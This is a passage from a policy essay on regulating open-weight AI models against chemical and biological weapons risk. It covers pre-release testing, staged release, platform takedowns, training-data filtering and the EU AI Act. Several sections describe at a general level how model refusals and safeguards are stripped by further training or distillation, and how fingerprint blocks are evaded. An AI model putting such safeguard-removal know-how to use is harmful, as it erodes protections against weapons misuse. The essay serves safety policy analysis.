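The review should come before publication and cover more than the model as released. Chaudhry and Klein would also have testers check whether further training could give the model dangerous abilities. That standard could become impossible to meet, since almost any capable model can learn something dangerous given enough data and money. Under a workable version, testers would check whether a person with a modest budget could get serious weapons help from the model after removing its refusals.

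A staged release would make the review more reliable. The developer would first offer the model on its own servers for two or three months, watch how people used it and fix the problems it found, and only then publish the weights. Competitors might pull ahead during the delay, but it is justified because nobody can reverse the publication of weights.

### Duties on hosts and cloud companies

MacCarthy wants a ban on models that fail their assessments. Governments would enforce it through the platforms that host weights, such as Hugging Face, and the cloud companies that rent out computers. The usual objection is that weights spread worldwide in minutes, so a ban would hamper law-abiding users while criminals downloaded copies abroad. He replies that governments ban guns and child-abuse images even though some people break those laws.

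He is right that inconvenience deters many people, and it would deter novices most. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at half a byte each, takes up 500 gigabytes, over 15 times the 32 gigabytes of memory on a high-end consumer graphics card. Most people would have to rent a server to run it at a useful speed. But the comparison with guns makes his case look stronger than it is, because police can seize guns one by one, while a single surviving copy of a model can supply everybody. A well-organised group would get hold of a copy, and smaller models that run on a laptop will improve.

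Platforms should have to remove a model promptly after an official finding, and whoever posted it should be able to appeal. Platforms could use digital fingerprints to block exact copies, but a trivial change to the file would get past this. Cloud companies could verify the identity of customers who rent large amounts of computing power, as California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required. They should not have to read everything their customers run, because many of those customers are hospitals, banks and laboratories with confidential data.

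MacCarthy also argues that people can strip the safeguards from closed models by training them further or by training a new model on their answers. That is sometimes true, but the developer of a closed model at least has a chance to notice the attempt and stop it.

### Rules on training data

Leaving dangerous material out of training data is one of the few safeguards that stay with a model after people download it. Chaudhry and Klein proposed requiring this by law, with new classification levels for information too hazardous to train on. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested such filtering in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) on models with 6.9 billion parameters. Filtering out text related to biological threats left the models' other abilities largely intact. The filtered models also withstood further training on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of biothreat-related text, far more than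 earlier safeguards had.

O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information if somebody supplied it in the question. A data rule would therefore work better against a novice who doesn't know what to look up than against a specialist with a collection of papers. Biological sequence models may also be easier to retrain, since researchers partly restored Evo 2's missing ability with data from 110 viruses.

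A rule requiring developers to filter training data would be difficult to draft. A list of forbidden documents could show attackers what to read, and a broad ban on virology material would ruin a model for medical use. Regulators could instead require developers of the most capable open-weight models to filter for CBRN hazards by a method of their choice, keep confidential records of the filtering, and test the model to show that it worked.

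### Open release under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act relaxes some documentation duties for free and open-source models, but not for those that pose systemic risk. Article 55 requires developers of such models to assess and mitigate that risk, whether they sell access or give the weights away. A company outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it. Posting weights in a public repository can count as placing the model on the European market.

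This is the right approach because danger is the deciding factor and open models get no leniency. The code of practice adds that safeguards should be robust enough for the company's planned method of distribution. For open weights, that means assuming users will try to remove them.

People who modify a model are mostly outside these rules. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a modifier normally takes on a developer's duties only after using more than a third of the computation that trained the original, which is far more than it takes to remove the model's refusals. The original developer therefore has to foresee the modification. A developer can also exclude Europe from its licence, as Meta did for some of its Llama 4 models. European companies would respect the exclusion, but an attacker could ignore it and download the same file.

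### If the developer is abroad

Suppose the hypothetical company with the chemical-weapons finding is based in a country with no AI safety law and plans to publish its model's weights. None of the treaties obliges the company itself to do anything. The Chemical Weapons Convention and Resolution 1540 require its government to have laws against helping people acquire chemical weapons, but those laws would probably not cover a developer that merely knew some downloader might misuse its model.

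European law would require the company to mitigate the risk if it made the weights available in Europe. California's SB 53 covers anyone who trains a large enough model and does not mention where they are based, so on paper it might require the company to publish a framework. Either law would be hard to enforce if the company had no staff, customers or assets in the jurisdiction. MacCarthy's best idea is to make safety testing a condition of access to the American market for every model, open or closed, foreign or domestic. This would give companies that want American customers a reason to comply, and it would give the US government something to offer in talks with China. A company that gave its model away for prestige, or with its government's support, would have much less to lose from being excluded.

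Before release, probably only the company, and perhaps its government, would know about the finding. After an open release, outsiders could test the model themselves and warn the public, so the finding would be harder to keep quiet than after a closed release. American or European officials could then order platforms to take the weights down and block the company's other products.

If the company ignored its finding and published the model anyway, it might face no penalty at home. Foreign fines would go unpaid unless the company had assets to seize. Copies of the model would remain in circulation, and governments would have to rely mainly on chemical suppliers and the police to stop a user from obtaining a weapon.
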